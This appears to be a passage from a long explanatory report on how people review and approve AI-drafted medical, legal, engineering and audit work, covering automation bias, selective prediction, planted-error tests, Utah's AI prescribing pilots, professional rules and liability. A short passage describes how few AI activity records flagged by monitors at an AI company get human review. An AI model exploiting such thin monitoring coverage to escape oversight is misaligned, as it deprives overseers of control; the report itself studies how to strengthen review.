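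If a clinic paid doctors for every "independent" diagnosis, they would probably just retype the AI's. Paying only when the AI reports low confidence avoids much of that, but it depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. If the AI confidently summarized a moving pain as "diffuse cramps", the doctor would not be offered the bonus in a case where they needed to open the transcript.

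### When correct advice stops a useful investigation

In the effort model, the danger comes from wrong drafts, but Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that a draft can make decisions worse even when everything in it is true. In their model, a person receives free advice, decides how much further investigation to pay for, and then acts. The person interprets the advice correctly and weighs costs and benefits perfectly, so the result doesn't depend on automation bias. Chen and colleagues measure decision quality as the average payoff of the final action, before subtracting the cost of investigating.

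If there are only two possible states of the world, advice never lowers decision quality on average. Suppose a doctor needs to know only whether a patient has appendicitis, and finds it worthwhile to keep investigating until the probability falls to 3% or rises to 50%. Advice that raises the initial estimate from 10% to 20% changes how often the doctor stops at each of those points, but not how certain the doctor is at either one. Advice that lowers the estimate to 1% leaves the doctor more certain than investigating would have. Chen and colleagues prove that the result holds for any set of actions and payoffs, and for a broad family of investigation costs.

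It can fail with three states. In their example, 30% of patients are low-risk and benefit slightly from a treatment (a payoff of 1), 60% have a condition that makes the treatment harmful (−3), and 10% are severely ill and benefit greatly (3). Leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of 0. Treating everyone would give an average payoff of 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × (−3) + 0.1 × 3 = −1.2, so a doctor who knew nothing more would treat nobody.

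Without an AI, investigating first is worthwhile for the doctor. Decision quality is then 0.364, and subtracting 0.244 for the effort of investigating leaves a net value of 0.120. If an AI identifies every severely ill patient without error, the doctor treats those patients at once. Among the rest, one third are low-risk and two thirds would be harmed by treatment, so treating them all would give an average value of about −1.67. Investigating could still identify the low-risk patients, but treating each one gains only 1, which is too little to justify the effort. The doctor therefore neither investigates nor treats the remaining patients, and decision quality falls to 0.300.

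Their solution implies the following treatment decisions for every 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Payoff if treated | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 low-risk | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| 600 whom treatment harms | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 severely ill | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| **Total payoff** | | **364** | **300** |

The AI finds 14 severely ill patients whom the doctor would have missed and spares nine people a harmful treatment. But 133 low-risk patients no longer get a treatment that would have helped them, and the total payoff falls by 17.6%.

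Whether this counts as harm depends on who bears the effort of investigating. The doctor is much better off, since the net value rises from 0.120 to 0.300. If the time saved goes to other patients, the AI may be a clear improvement. But if the clinic has already paid for that time and the doctor just avoids tedious work, the patients have lost something and nobody else has gained much. The loss would not show up in a record of the drafts' accuracy, because the AI made no errors.

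Similarly, an AI might correctly rule out appendicitis in a patient with abdominal pain, and the doctor might then skip the urine test that would have found a kidney infection.

Chen and colleagues also find that advice can spread attention too thinly. In one example with three serious categories of patient and one routine category, advice that a patient is probably routine draws effort away from telling the serious categories apart. The loss is under 1%, so the example mainly shows that such harm is possible. They also prove that wherever harmful advice is possible, an AI can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers decision quality and only later raises it. A clinic therefore can't assume that each improvement in its AI will improve care. These results are theoretical and use no data from real doctors, but they suggest a clinic could track how many follow-up tests and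 record checks its doctors order before and after it introduces AI drafts.

### Judging before seeing the draft

The clinic could protect the doctor's investigation by showing the doctor the transcript and asking for a diagnosis before revealing the AI's. The doctor could still change the diagnosis afterward, but wouldn't start from the AI's framing.

There is less direct evidence for this than its popularity suggests. Holstein and colleagues describe earlier experiments with "forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an answer, as promising, but note that overreliance has persisted. They also cite a study in which people who used AI from the start showed less brain activity than people who first worked alone, but less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean less accurate diagnoses.

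Having the doctor read the case first doesn't seem to be enough. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave clinicians the full details of a case before showing them an AI's predictions, but did not ask them to commit to an answer in between. Wrong predictions still made the clinicians' treatment decisions clearly less accurate. If judging first helps, committing to an answer probably matters more than reading the case first.

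A written first judgment also records what the doctor would have concluded without the draft. If doctors regularly change "possible appendicitis" to "gastroenteritis" after seeing the AI's draft, the clinic can follow up those patients to find out whether the change was wise.

Asking doctors for a first judgment before they see the AI's draft takes up most of the time the AI was supposed to save, since they have to think through every case. A doctor in a hurry can still avoid the effort by typing "probably gastroenteritis" after ten seconds and waiting for the AI's draft. A clinic could save some of that time by asking for a first judgment only in a random share of cases, or in those where an examination is most likely to change the decision.

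### Withholding some of the AI's outputs

Instead of delaying the draft, a clinic could hide the parts that are likely to mislead. In this approach, called *selective prediction*, the AI gives an answer when it is likely to help and otherwise leaves the question to the person. Simulations usually assume that people who get no answer behave as if there were no AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

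The clinicians handled cases of acute respiratory failure, which were based on 45 real cases. Three common causes of the condition are pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease called COPD, and a patient can have more than one. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either all the AI's predictions or a version that withheld the harmful ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The table gives the results for the predictions the researchers had marked as potentially harmful.

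| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated the overtreatment, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when the AI showed a wrong prediction. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a withheld pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, even though each of them had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The predictions that were still shown may also have made the other causes easier to think of. In respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may be worse than giving an unneeded one, so the method could leave patients worse off than if their clinicians had no AI.

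Compared with working without AI, clinicians using it missed a larger share of treatments, by 2 percentage points among those who had used decision-support tools before and 13 points among those who had not. This suggests that people can learn what it means when the AI makes no suggestion. But the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, and the researchers had not designed the study to compare the two groups.

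The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so they withheld every wong prediction and few correct ones. This gave the method an advantage, because a system in real use would have to estimate which predictions were wrong. On the other hand, the experiment used written cases in an online survey, and clinicians might think harder about a real patient after a message telling them to decide without the AI's prediction.

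At the abdominal-pain clinic, a note with the appendicitis line left blank could be riskier than no note. Jabbour and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in wildlife conservation in which participants saw either all of the AI's input or none of it, and withholding it did reduce the harm from wrong advice. Sending the doctor only the transcript, with a prompt to assess each serious cause, would be closer to that arrangement but would take more of the doctor's time.

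### Planting flawed drafts

None of these designs measures whether a clinic's doctors are catching errors. To find out, the clinic could slip in a few drafts that it knows to be wrong and count how many the doctors stop. The simulation with 18 replies to patients did this for research, and a clinic could do it routinely.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure for AI companies, which increasingly let AI agents do their research. The researchers, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, want companies to report the share of deliberately flawed proposals that their staff override when authorising major decisions, such as releasing a model. The method has long been used elsewhere. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and US clinical laboratories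 must test samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to them. For people who review the work of AI agents, the method is so far only a proposal, and Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind.

Planted errors also give the approver a reason to check. Suppose a doctor is right 99% of the time after checking a case, and λ / (γ + β) is 0.02 for that doctor. The doctor accepts any draft that is at least 97% likely to be right, and so never checks an AI that is right 98% of the time. If the clinic replaces one draft in 50 with a flawed one, only about 96% of the drafts on the screen are right, and checking becomes worthwhile. This works only if missing a planted error is about as bad for the doctor as missing a real one.

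Measuring one doctor's catch rate takes many planted drafts. If a doctor stops 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%, but planting 100 drafts at one per working day takes around five months. The clinic must also count how many correct drafts the doctor rejects, since a doctor who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

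The clinic would need a reliable way to block each planted message, so that a missed one never reached a patient. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A planted draft can test whether a doctor compares the note with the transcript, but the clinic would also need to hire an actor to play the patient to test whether the doctor would notice a rigid abdomen.

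### Checking a sample

A doctor who spends 40 seconds on each draft can review 90 in an hour. Reviewing a sample of nine instead would allow more than six minutes for each. That is enough time for real checking, but the other 81 drafts would go through unseen.

Reviewing a random sample is likely to catch common faults but miss rare ones. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician reviews a random 10%. If 1% of the prescriptions are wrong, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten errors. If only one prescription is wrong, the chance is 10%. Deliberately choosing riskier cases improves the odds, but only for risks that someone has thought of.

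When AI produces more work than people can read, they may review only a tiny sample. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week as possibly harmful, and that people review about 50 of them. The software that selects those 50 strongly influences what the reviewers find out.

### Loosening in stages in Utah

Utah's acne pilot requires prior approval for the first 100 patients, then moves to review afterwards and finally to sampling. ABC News reports that physicians check the final sample monthly, but Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) report weekly checks.

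The AI can choose only from preapproved skin treatments, based on photographs and structured answers, and it does not handle severe acne. These restrictions limit the harm an unreviewed error can do, and probably protect patients more than any of the reviews do.

The stages are a sensible response to the effort problem. Physicians do the most checking when the AI is new and errors are most likely to turn up, and the pilot doesn't rely on them to stay alert through thousands of nearly identical approvals. But the early stages are small. Even if 3% of patients had a serious reaction, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. After 500 patients without one, a rate above roughly 0.6% is unlikely.

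Requiring physicians to agree with the AI in 95% of cases doesn't ensure that they review its prescriptions carefully. A physician who approved every prescription unread would produce 100% agreement, and would move the pilot to its next stage sooner than a careful colleague. Reviewers can also have a stake in the result. Nolla Health's chief medical adviser belongs to the physician team that oversees the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. That doesn't mean the team is careless, but the agreement figure would be more convincing if physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, or if the state planted a few unsuitable prescriptions among the real ones.

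Utah started an earlier pilot in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out larger stages. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Patients can ask for a human physician at any point. Pharmacists know which renewals come from the AI and can refer them to a physician, so someone outside the company can still stop a bad renewal once physicians no longer approve each one in advance.

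After about three months, the pilot was still in its first stage. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that there had been no reports of serious safety incidents, and that Doctronic rated disagreements between its AI and the physicians as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including the staged reviews, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But in April 2026 the state's own Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

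Any scheme that relaxes review after a set number of patients also needs a rule for when the AI changes. If a company replaces its model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews apply to a system that no longer writes the prescriptions. Returning to prior approval for the next 100 patients would be slow, but without it the new model would get less oversight because of the old model's record.

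## What professional rules and laws demand of the approver

Professional rules are supposed to stop approvers from signing AI drafts without checking them, which incentives can encourage. Almost all of these rules make the approver answerable for the draft, but they differ much more in what the approver must do before signing. Some apply to the approver, some to the employer, and some to the company that makes the software. A doctor at the abdominal-pain clinic could therefore be fully accountable for a draft even if no rule specified how she should check it.

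### Lawyers and the duty to supervise

The American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of generative AI, in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, because state authorities license and discipline lawyers, but most states base their rules on the ABA's. Under the opinion, a lawyer must independently verify an AI's output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. For example, a lawyer who has read a small batch of contracts and found the AI's summaries accurate may not need to read every contract in a larger batch. But a lawyer must check the AI's analysis and citations before filing a brief.

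The opinion also draws on the duty to supervise non-lawyers, which covers paralegals and outside contractors. Managers must set clear policies on when staff may use AI, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow their professional duties when using it. A lawyer who buys an AI service should also look into how the vendor protects client information. These duties mostly concern the people who use or supply the AI and don't specify how to supervise the software itself.

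The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, also approaches AI through supervision. On 12 June, it updated its guidance *Effective supervision* (SRA, 2026) after a Court of Appeal ruling on litigation work that solicitors delegate to staff who are not authorised to conduct it themselves. The update included a short passage on AI. Under the guidance, firms should make sure that AI-assisted work receives "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement", and an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility for it. The guidance adds no new duties, but the SRA takes it into account when deciding whether a firm has met its existing ones.

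The AI passage doesn't define "appropriate", but the rest of the guidance suggests what it could mean. The amount of checking should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, how much judgment the work takes, and how competent the person doing it is. A supervisor might need to know something about every high-risk file, but could review a small sample of low-risk, standardised work. That sample should include work the junior did not ask the supervisor to look at. Applied to AI, this would mean that a firm should also review some drafts the AI doesn't mark as uncertain.

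In one of the SRA's fictional cases, six paralegals used a detailed template to advise buyers on a developer's leases. The template worked until the developer changed its standard terms. The firm kept using it, and the paralegals didn't realise they had to read the leases as well. The supervising partner never sampled the advice, so the error went unnoticed for more than five years. An AI system that drafts from an outdated template could cause the same problem, and a lawyer who checked each letter only for clarity and tone would miss it.

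The SRA set a more specific test for court documents in a warning notice on 17 August 2026. According to the SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation, and supports their argument, so confirming only that the case exists is not enough. The notice is in force, and solicitors who fail to have proper regard to it risk disciplinary action. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Solicitors Journal's *SRA cautions on AI use in law* (2026).

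California has proposed similar wording. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would require lawyers to ensure that no authority they submit to a court is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. Lawyers would also have to use professional judgment about what they put into an AI and what it produces. The State Bar revised the proposal after a first round of comments and accepted a second round until 6 August 2026. Colorado's supreme court has already approved amendments. A new section on technology reminds lawyers of their continuing responsibilities when they use AI, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct*.

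These rules also limit what an approver may tell the AI. The SRA warns that entering client information into a public tool will probably breach confidentiality and may permanently waive legal privilege, the client's right to keep communications with a lawyer secret. Under California's proposal, exposing information to an AI tool would count as revealing it if there is a substantial risk of misuse. The lawyer whose client secretly knew about the damp therefore has a professional duty to find out how the firm's system stores information before typing that fact in.

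In February 2026, Oregon's state bar issued Formal Opinion 2026-208 on AI that interviews people, as the clinic's does. The opinion addresses whether law firms may let AI agents talk to prospective clients without a lawyer present. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) gives the answer as "Yes, qualified". The qualifications include understanding how the tool works. A lawyer who approves an AI's summary of such an interview would need that understanding to guess which questions the AI might have failed to ask.

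### Engineers and responsible charge

Engineering has the strictest rule about when the approver must be involved. In the United States, engineers may put their personal seal on drawings and reports only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as active engagement "from conception to completion". An engineer who only reviews a drawing after someone else has prepared it does not qualify.

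NSPE's ethics board applied this definition to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In this hypothetical case, an environmental engineer has lost the mentor who used to review his drafts, so he uses AI to write a report on groundwater contamination and to draw plans for changes at the same site. He checks the report thoroughly, comparing its key facts with journal articles, but gives the plans only a cursory review and adjusts a few details to suit the site. The client then finds that some dimensions don't line up and that the plans lack safety features required by local regulations.

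The board found the use of AI for the plans acceptable in principle, but held that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge. In the board's view, AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. Engineers should set guidelines and constraints for the AI, as they would for an intern, then challenge its recommendations and understand the results before accepting them.

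The board decided that the report was under the engineer's direction and control because he had checked and adjusted it so carefully. It still criticised him for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. The finding on direction and control is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the society's definition, since the AI had written the report's first draft too. One possible explanation is that the engineer had been studying the groundwater for more than a year, so he was involved in the report's substance before the AI wrote any of it.

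The ethics ruling is not law, but state licensing rules contain similar tests. Wisconsin's rule, as published by the Wisconsin Legislature, lists things that do not count as supervision, including casual review of finished drawings and accepting responsibility for work without controlling it. In North Carolina, engineers must have the authority to change or reject work throughout its development and must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, according to training slides from the state's transportation department, NCDOT (2026). The state's licensing board, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, applied this rule to AI on 16 July 2025. Under its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), engineers remain fully responsible however much AI they use.

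The doctor at the abdominal-pain clinic would probably fail the engineering test, because she first hears of the patient after the AI has written its diagnosis. The clinic could involve her earlier by having her write the AI's interview questions and decide which answers should always lead to an appointment. That would give her some control over the process, but she still wouldn't direct the work on an individual patient, and an engineer in the same position might not be allowed to seal the result.

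### Auditors and confidence in the tool

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published guidance on generative and agentic AI on 30 March 2026. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) says that no other audit regulator had issued such guidance and that the human auditor remains accountable in all cases. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* explains that existing standards make the firm responsible for quality under ISQM (UK) 1 and the engagement partner responsible under ISA (UK) 220. The guidance codifies good practice and leaves firms to decide how to meet those standards.

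Under the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), a reviewer needs enough expertise to spot likely errors and should judge whether the AI's output is complete, accurate, internally consistent, and consistent with what the reviewer knows about the company. For example, a partner who has seen a half-empty warehouse may doubt an AI's finding that stock levels are normal, even if every document supports it.

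The review may also involve forming an independent view. If an AI lists the ways a company's accounts might be wrong, the auditor could write a separate list and compare the two. This would help catch omissions, which are hard to spot by reading the AI's list alone. But the FRC doesn't require it in every case.

How much review an audit firm needs depends on what else it has done to make the tool reliable. If the tool performs well in testing and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing is a weaker guide to how the tool will perform, so the review may need to be more extensive. Engineers, by contrast, cannot substitute software testing for their own involvement in the design.

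The FRC even accepts that a firm might reasonably use a tool that makes more mistakes. Suppose that 20 of a company's 2,000 contracts contain an unusual clause that affects its accounts. An auditor who reads a random 60 contracts perfectly will find, on average, less than one of the 20. An AI that reads all 2,000 and catches the clause 90% of the time will find 18. The AI's reading of any single contract is less reliable than the auditor's, but the audit as a whole may be less likely to miss the problem. (The numbers are invented, and an auditor who found one such clause would normally look for others.)

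Even a correct output can mislead an approver who misunderstands what it covers. In one of the FRC's examples, an AI tool checks whether contracts contain leases and summarises the relevant sections. An auditor assumes the summaries cover the whole contracts and doesn't look for other obligations. Similarly, a doctor might take "no red flags reported" to mean that the AI had asked about every red flag.

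For AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, the FRC describes control points where a person reviews interim work or authorises the next action. A firm might place one after a set amount of activity, or before the agent takes a particularly important action. If a clinic's AI could order blood tests, for instance, a doctor might have to approve the order as well as the final diagnosis.

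The guidance also addresses software changes, a problem that Utah's staged pilots left unresolved. The FRC's reasons for certifying a tool again include updates that materially alter its performance, new uses, observed performance problems and the passage of time.

### Doctors and the independent-review test

Since the 21st Century Cures Act was enacted in December 2016, US federal law has included a test of whether a clinician can check an AI's reasoning. The test applies to the software rather than the clinician. Software that passes is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not oversee it as one. If the software fails, it can still be sold, but the FDA may regulate it as a device.

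The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current reading of the test. Software must meet four criteria to be exempt from device regulation. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support or give recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

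For this last criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how it works, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The professional should also be able to see what is unusual or unknown about the individual patient, including any missing data. A doctor at the clinic might see "no examination, temperature not taken" beside the diagnosis. The FDA also recommends putting the most important information first, since a doctor who has to search through ten pages may not find it.

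Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA cites automation bias here, and distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because no advice appeared. According to National Law Review, the FDA added in the 2026 version that it considers both how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is.

The FDA generally expects software to offer more than one option, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software could use symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results to suggest a single diagnosis if the alternatives are "highly improbable". It could also recommend a single care pathway for patients with chronic back pain, but not for patients with acute back pain from an injury.

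The abdominal-pain AI would probably fail the test. In the earlier example, 10% of patients with a "gastroenteritis, treat at home" draft had appendicitis, so appendicitis was not highly improbable. Listing it as a second possibility might solve that problem, but the AI could still fail because some abdominal pain is urgent. The FDA also treats software that makes recommendations directly to patients as a device. At the clinic, the doctor is supposed to approve the message first, but g-AMIE gave some individual advice too early in a tenth of its consultations. The AI systems that drafted X-ray reports would fail because they analyse images, even if a radiologist could review every line.

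The test's main weakness is that it covers what the software is intended to make possible, not what happens in a particular clinic. A product could pass and still be used in a clinic whose quota leaves the doctor as little time as she would have in an emergency.

### Insurance denials

Some US states require a licensed professional to make the decision when an insurer refuses to pay for care. California's Senate Bill 1120, in effect since 1 January 2025, lets insurers use AI to help review requests. But only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

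Under Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review a claim or prior authorisation request before the insurer denies it on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. A medical director who approved a batch of AI-drafted denials without opening the files would clearly break this rule. The law sets no minimum review time, so it is less clear how much she would have to read to comply.

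Both laws require a human for refusals and leave insurers freer to automate approvals. Professionals can then spend their time on the decisions where a mistake is most likely to hurt the patient, although insurers lose money when they approve unnecessary treatment. The clinic could do the same by having a doctor approve every "treat at home" message and sending invitations to an appointment automatically. The doctor would have fewer drafts to read, and only those that could tell someone with appendicitis to stay home.

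### When a human decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every decision.

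Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement in a decision has to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the authorities' view, a decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if an employee routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result.

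The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. But the German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract.

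One reason was that people could otherwise lose their protection, because SCHUFA could deny having decided anything, while the bank, which had made the formal decision, could not explain the score. American bank staff in a similar position told researchers that they had to explain decisions they hadn't made.

The ruling could matter for AI drafts in general. If doctors at an EU clinic nearly always accepted "treat at home", a patient could argue that the AI had made the decision when it wrote the draft. But SCHUFA was about a score passing from one company to another, and the court did not consider a professional who reads a full transcript. A low override rate would not settle whether the AI had made the decision, so the clinic would do better to show what its doctors examined and when they disagreed. It has a strong reason to show this, because an automated decision based on health data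 generally requires the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that a human overseer can understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

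Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moves this date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A diagnostic AI would usually fall into the second group because it is a medical device.

The AI Act is meant to make good oversight possible before anyone uses the system. Under the GDPR, a court or regulator can review a particular decision afterwards and ask whether a human really influenced it. If an approver has every control that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for but never uses any of them, the decision might still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

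### What reasons the affected person can demand

The GDPR lets people subject to an automated decision ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice explained what this means in a February 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, which a complicated formula would not provide. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

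At the clinic, such an explanation could be "if you had reported pain moving to the lower right, the system would have recommended an appointment". A patient who *had* reported exactly that could then point out the mistake. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This rule resembles the compromise for an approver's confidential reasons, in which someone independent can check what the patient can't see.

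In most cases where Article 22 allows an automated decision, the person affected can ask for a human to step in, can give their own view, and can contest the result. But these rights apply only if the decision is automated. A clinic whose doctors review drafts properly may therefore owe its patients less of an explanation under this part of the GDPR than a clinic whose doctors approve everything unread. Its patients may find it harder to learn what the AI contributed, even though they have had a better review.

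Article 86 of the AI Act would partly close this gap. It lets people whose rights are significantly affected ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final decision. But it applies only to certain high-risk uses that the Act lists individually, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and doesn't generally cover AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device. In practice, it also depends on the delayed high-risk rules.

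US disclosure rules vary by field. Californian insurers that deny care must clearly explain the decision, including the criteria they used and the clinical reasons. California's proposed rules for lawyers would require them to consider whether to tell clients about their use of AI, depending on factors such as the risks and how new the technology is. The NSPE's ethics board found that engineers have no general duty to tell clients about AI unless the contract requires it, though it recommended considering disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

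### Proving that a review was real

Regulators look at whether the approver had a realistic chance to do the work, though none of these rules sets a minimum review time. The SRA tells firms to consider how many people each supervisor oversees and what other work the supervisor has. In another of its fictional cases, a lawyer who worked three days a week was supposed to supervise 12 paralegals handling consumer claims. He could see the list of files but discussed cases only when someone asked him a question. After the SRA investigated, the firm hired three more full-time lawyers and had supervisors check randomly chosen files from every paralegal each month. On the same principles, a clinic would have trouble defending a workload of 90 drafts an hour for one doctor.

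That lawyer was a poor choice to supervise consumer claims because his earlier experience was in criminal litigation. But approvers don't have to be better than the person or system they supervise. The SRA describes a solicitor with three years' experience who supervises a colleague with 20, and considers this manageable if the solicitor has suitable controls and the roles are clear. Similarly, a doctor could approve drafts from an AI that is more accurate than she is on average, provided she knows enough to recognise when a draft is wrong.

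An approver's access to the evidence depends partly on how the AI tool is designed. In an FRC example, an AI summarises a company's board minutes and links each statement to the passage it came from, so an auditor can check a doubtful sentence without rereading a year of minutes. The clinic could link each line of the note to the patient's own words. The doctor would then see that "diffuse cramps" came from a message about pain moving to the lower right. Links would not reveal a symptom that the note had left out, so she would still need the full transcript.

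The approver must also be free to refuse. Engineers in North Carolina need authority to reject work both during the process and at the end, and European regulators look for someone who has the power to change the result. A formal right to refuse might not satisfy those regulators if the employer punished people for using it. For example, a clinic that disciplined doctors for overriding more than 5% of drafts would struggle to show that the doctors' approvals were free.

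Approvers need records to show any of this later. North Carolina's engineering board wants licensees to keep the data they put into an AI and the data that came out, along with calculations and drawings. Another set of training slides from NCDOT emphasises that the burden of showing responsible charge is on the engineer. For solicitors, the SRA passes on firms' suggestions that emails, file notes and time records can show supervision, and that a supervisor who edits a document should explain the changes. It doesn't expect a record of every informal conversation. In the FRC's example, the auditor notes on the file that an AI tool helped focus the review of the minutes, and how its output affected any further work and the conclusions.

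For the clinic, a useful record would include the transcript, the AI's original draft, the software version, what the doctor opened, and what she changed and why. It should also cover the drafts she accepted, since those could send a patient home with appendicitis. A short note such as "read transcript, no migration of pain, advised to return if worse" shows more than a signature, but it would show almost nothing if the software filled it in automatically.

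A review can be well documented and still be poor, because a doctor with enough time, the right training and full access to the transcript may still miss an error. None of these rules requires employers to measure how often their reviewers catch wrong drafts, for example by planting a few. The FRC comes closest, since it wants firms to test the AI tool itself and recognises that human review may not reliably find the tool's mistakes. It suggests that a firm in that position may want tighter rules on when and how its staff can use the tool.

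## Who is liable when an approved conclusion is wrong

A regulator can discipline a doctor who approves drafts without reading them, but that doesn't compensate the patient. In the appendicitis case, the AI recorded the patient's moving pain as "diffuse cramps", the doctor approved the draft without opening the transcript, and the patient's appendix ruptured. He can sue the doctor, the clinic that employs her, the company that developed the AI, or all three, but he has to prove something different against each.

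### The doctor's negligence

Malpractice claims in the United States and Germany depend on duty, breach and causation, the usual elements of negligence (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Duty should be easy to establish here even though the doctor never met the patient, because she decided how to treat him.

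A wrong diagnosis is a breach only if no reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision in the same circumstances. American juries usually decide this after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive. An expert for the patient might say that any careful doctor would have opened a transcript that was on the same screen as the note. The doctor's side might reply that careful doctors with forty seconds per draft rely on the note. This is a better defence for the doctor than for the clinic, because the clinic set that pace.

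The patient's claim can fail on causation even if the doctor was plainly careless. If a prompt appointment would have prevented the rupture in 70 of 100 patients like him, he can show that proper review would probably have prevented his. But if his appendix had probably ruptured before the doctor saw the draft, her carelessness probably made no difference to the rupture. German law is more favorable to patients when the error was gross, because the court presumes that the error caused the harm and the doctor has to disprove it.

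### The employer's two kinds of liability

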